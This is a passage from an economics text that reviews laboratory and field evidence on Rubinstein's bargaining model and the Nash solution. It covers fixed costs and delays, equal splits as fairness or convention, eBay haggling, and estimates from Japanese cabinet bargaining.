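Weg and Zwick tested a related idea in 1994 by letting players quit. Their subjects divided $20, with one player paying 10 cents a round and the other $2. Quitting left both players with nothing but the costs they had already run up. Since a player could never gain by quitting, the option should make no difference. But by the third time they played, when the low-cost player went first, that player got at least 80% of the $20 in 59% of the games without the option and in none of the games with it. Players quit in only 4 of 108 games.

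In a 1999 experiment with a pie of HK$50, Zwick and Chen varied how much each player lost by refusing an offer. The theory predicts that the low-cost player gets at least 90% of the pie, however large the difference in costs. When a refusal cost their opponent more, high-cost players made more counter-offers that left themselves worse off, and when it cost them more, they made fewer. They seem to have been willing to give up money for fairness, but less willing as the price rose.

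These results give limited support for using the Nash solution. The alternating-offer game predicted worst with percentage discounting, the version that leads to the Nash solution as the rounds get shorter. It predicted best with fixed costs, but shortening the rounds in that version doesn't lead to the Nash solution.

### Making people wait for their money

A shrinking pie is only a substitute for impatience, and it requires arithmetic that subjects may do badly. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, used real delays. All the bargaining took place in one session, but each refusal postponed a player's eventual payment by either a week or a month. The delay was set at random, and both players knew its length. Each refusal also carried a 25% chance of ending the game.

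Players with weekly delays did significantly better than players with monthly delays, which supports the prediction about relative patience. The difference averaged less than 3.5% of the pie. About half of first proposals were equal splits, and players agreed immediately in close to three quarters of the games.

The small difference may be consistent with the theory. Heggedal and McKay measured the patience of a different group of subjects and found average discount factors of 0.870 for a week and 0.836 for a month. With those figures and the 25% risk of breakdown, a first proposer should get about 63% with weekly delays and 59% with monthly ones, a gap of about 4 points. By this rough calculation, relative patience mattered about as much as the theory predicts. The many equal splits are harder to reconcile with the theory, since a first proposer of either type should have kept around 60%.

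Kim and colleagues also found that people did not discount at a constant rate. When everyone had to wait an extra week for payment, even after an immediate agreement, the weekly players no longer had a significant advantage. If people discounted at a constant rate, the extra week would have reduced every payoff by the same percentage and preserved the advantage. Weights based on a single discount rate for each party may therefore be inaccurate when an immediate agreement brings immediate payment.

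Heggedal and McKay used the same kind of delay in games with two or three rounds and got less encouraging results. Given the patience they measured, the theory predicted first offers of about 84% of the pie with two rounds and 11% with three, but the actual averages were 46% and 45%. Equal splits made up about half of first offers, compared with 13% to 34% when the pie shrank. In a third version, players had to wait a week for the next round, and offers again hardly changed with the number of rounds.

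In an earlier experiment, in 2001, Paola Manzini measured each subject's discount factor and told it to the proposer, but the proposers' offers were almost unrelated to it. Kim and colleagues think their approach works better because it doesn't depend on measuring anyone's patience accurately. In their data, too, measured patience predicted individuals' behavior poorly.

### What else could explain equal splits

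In experiments with unequal discount factors, players divided the pie almost equally even when one of them had a large advantage in theory. An equal split of money therefore does not always mean equal bargaining power, although economists often read it that way. The usual alternative explanation is a taste for fairness. People may also choose an equal split because it is a focal point, an outcome that each expects the other to expect, whether or not they think it is fair.

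Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and others found a way to test the Nash solution without knowing anyone's attitude to risk. In their design, which Crawford (2013) describes in *Behavioural Economics*, two people bargained freely over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket added one percentage point to its holder's chance of winning a personal prize, typically $5 for one person and $20 for the other. Since each person could only win or lose, their utility rose in proportion to their number of tickets. The Nash solution was therefore 50 tickets each, regardless of what the prizes were or who knew about them.

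When the players knew only their own prizes, almost all of them agreed on 50 tickets each. When they knew both prizes, their agreements gave the $5 player, on average, about halfway between 50 tickets and the 80 that would equalise expected winnings. Neither the Nash solution nor the equilibrium of an offer game can explain the change, because knowing the other player's prize does not alter the frontier or the disagreement point.

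In a further experiment, the prizes were in chips that the players could later exchange for money. When players knew each other's prizes in chips but not in dollars, they went back to splitting the tickets about equally. If only the structure of the game mattered, knowing the chip values should have had the same effect as knowing the dollar values.

Simple fairness can't explain all of these results either. When only the $20 players knew both prizes, they usually kept quiet about their own. Many $5 players suspected a bad deal, but most accepted 50 tickets anyway because it was the only equal division that both players could identify. Crawford interprets this as players using shared ideas about fairness to coordinate. Across the experiments, players failed to agree in 8% to 33% of cases, most often when they knew enough to argue for more than one equal division or when it was unclear who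 knew what.

Changing what people are used to is another way to distinguish a fixed idea of fairness from a convention. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* (2007), by Ken Binmore, Joseph Swierzbinski and Chris Tomlinson, uses this approach in a version of Rubinstein's game with unequal discount factors. Subjects first played against robots programmed to settle on a particular outcome, such as equal payoffs or the largest total. When they then played each other, they began as they had learned to play against the robots, but gradually moved to an equilibrium. The paper finds that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. A model in which players adjust to recent agreements predicted the direction in which opening proposals moved, but it predicted the size of the movement only when it included a tendency to refuse unequal offers.

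Bargainers are also drawn to compromise itself. In *What Price Compromise?*, Bone, Hey and Suckling (2006) designed a test in which the compromise and the Nash solution differ, and subjects often agreed on the compromise.

If borrowing costs change, an equal split that reflects the bargainers' equal patience should shift, but one that reflects a convention may not.

### Haggling outside the laboratory

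Online marketplaces record far more offers than a laboratory can. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018) studied 88 million eBay listings that invited offers, more than 25 million of which led to back-and-forth bargaining. Players with more bargaining power typically got better terms, which broadly fits the theory. But players also tended to make offers halfway between the two sides' positions.

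In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found that bargainers tend to split the difference between the two most recent offers. The pattern appeared in seven settings, including used cars, injury claims, Indian auto rickshaws and international tariffs. If a seller asks for $200 and the buyer offers $160, the seller's most common next offer is $180. The person receiving an offer is also more likely to accept the midpoint than a slightly more generous offer. This is hard to explain if people care only about the price, unless a generous offer leads them to expect further concessions.

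The midpoint between two offers is not the Nash solution. Suppose the seller would accept anything above $120 and the buyer would pay up to $300. If both value money in proportion to the amount and neither has another use for the time, the symmetric Nash solution splits the $180 gain equally, at a price of $210. If the buyer opens at $160 and the seller at $200, the midpoint is $180, which gives the seller a gain of $60 and the buyer $120. If the buyer had opened at $100 instead, the midpoint would have been $150, but the Nash price would still be $210.

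The midpoint between the last two offers would split the true gain equally if, for example, each side's offer were exactly the other side's limit. But then both sides would know each other's limits, and in Rubinstein's game with that knowledge, the first offer would be accepted. Keniston and colleagues suggest that people see the gap between the last two offers as the potential gain. If a seller asks for $100 and the buyer counters with $50, the seller can't rule out that the buyer would pay almost $100, and the buyer can't rule out that the seller would take little more than $50. Splitting that gap equally then looks fair, although neither side knows the true gain. They also show that midpoint offers can be part of an equilibrium with private information, but so can many other patterns.

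Private information makes these data only an indirect test of the Nash solution. A researcher who can't observe the two limits can't work out the Nash price. A failed negotiation isn't clear evidence against immediate agreement either, because the two sides may have had nothing to gain from a deal. In the used-car data, 41% of the negotiations ended without one. The study also has to leave out negotiations with fewer than three offers, so it excludes all those that ended at the first offer, which is the outcome Rubinstein's theory predicts. According to Kim and colleagues, field evidence on whether patience gets a bargainer a better deal in such markets is scarce and at best weakly favourable.

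### Estimating both theories from the same cabinets

Researchers can also fit the two theories to the same outcomes and see which fits better. *Estimating Noncooperative and Cooperative Models of Bargaining* (Mitsutsune and Adachi, 2011) does this with Japanese cabinets from 1958 to 1993, when factions of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party bargained over ministries. Nobody can observe what a ministry is worth to a faction, so the paper estimates the values that best match the payoffs each theory predicts.

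In the estimates, a faction's bargaining weight, p, is almost exactly its share of the party's seats. With disagreement payoffs of zero, the weighted Nash solution gives the faction p. In the noncooperative model, p is also the faction's chance of making any later proposal, and every faction must agree. A faction that isn't proposing gets delta times p, and the proposer gets 1 - delta plus delta times its own p. The Nash solution is the special case in which delta equals 1.

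The estimated delta was 0.836, and the noncooperative model fitted slightly better. Mitsutsune and Adachi take this as a sign that the timing of offers matters, but a statistical test could not reject the Nash solution. The test statistic was 0.09, and rejection at the 5% level required a value above 3.84. The estimates differed mainly in the value of being prime minister, which was 25% of the cabinet's total value in the noncooperative model and 10.5% under the Nash solution.

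The estimates also show why the test was so inconclusive. The prime minister's faction always made the proposal, so an advantage from proposing can't be distinguished from a more valuable post. Multiplying the Nash estimate for every post by 0.836 and adding the remaining 0.164 to the prime minister's gives the noncooperative estimates. The finance ministry goes from 5.3% to 4.4%, for example, and the prime minister's post from 10.5% to 25.2%. Other values of delta would fit the allocation of ministries almost equally well. Separating the theories would require an independent measure of the value of the prime minister's post, or cabinets in which another faction made the proposal.
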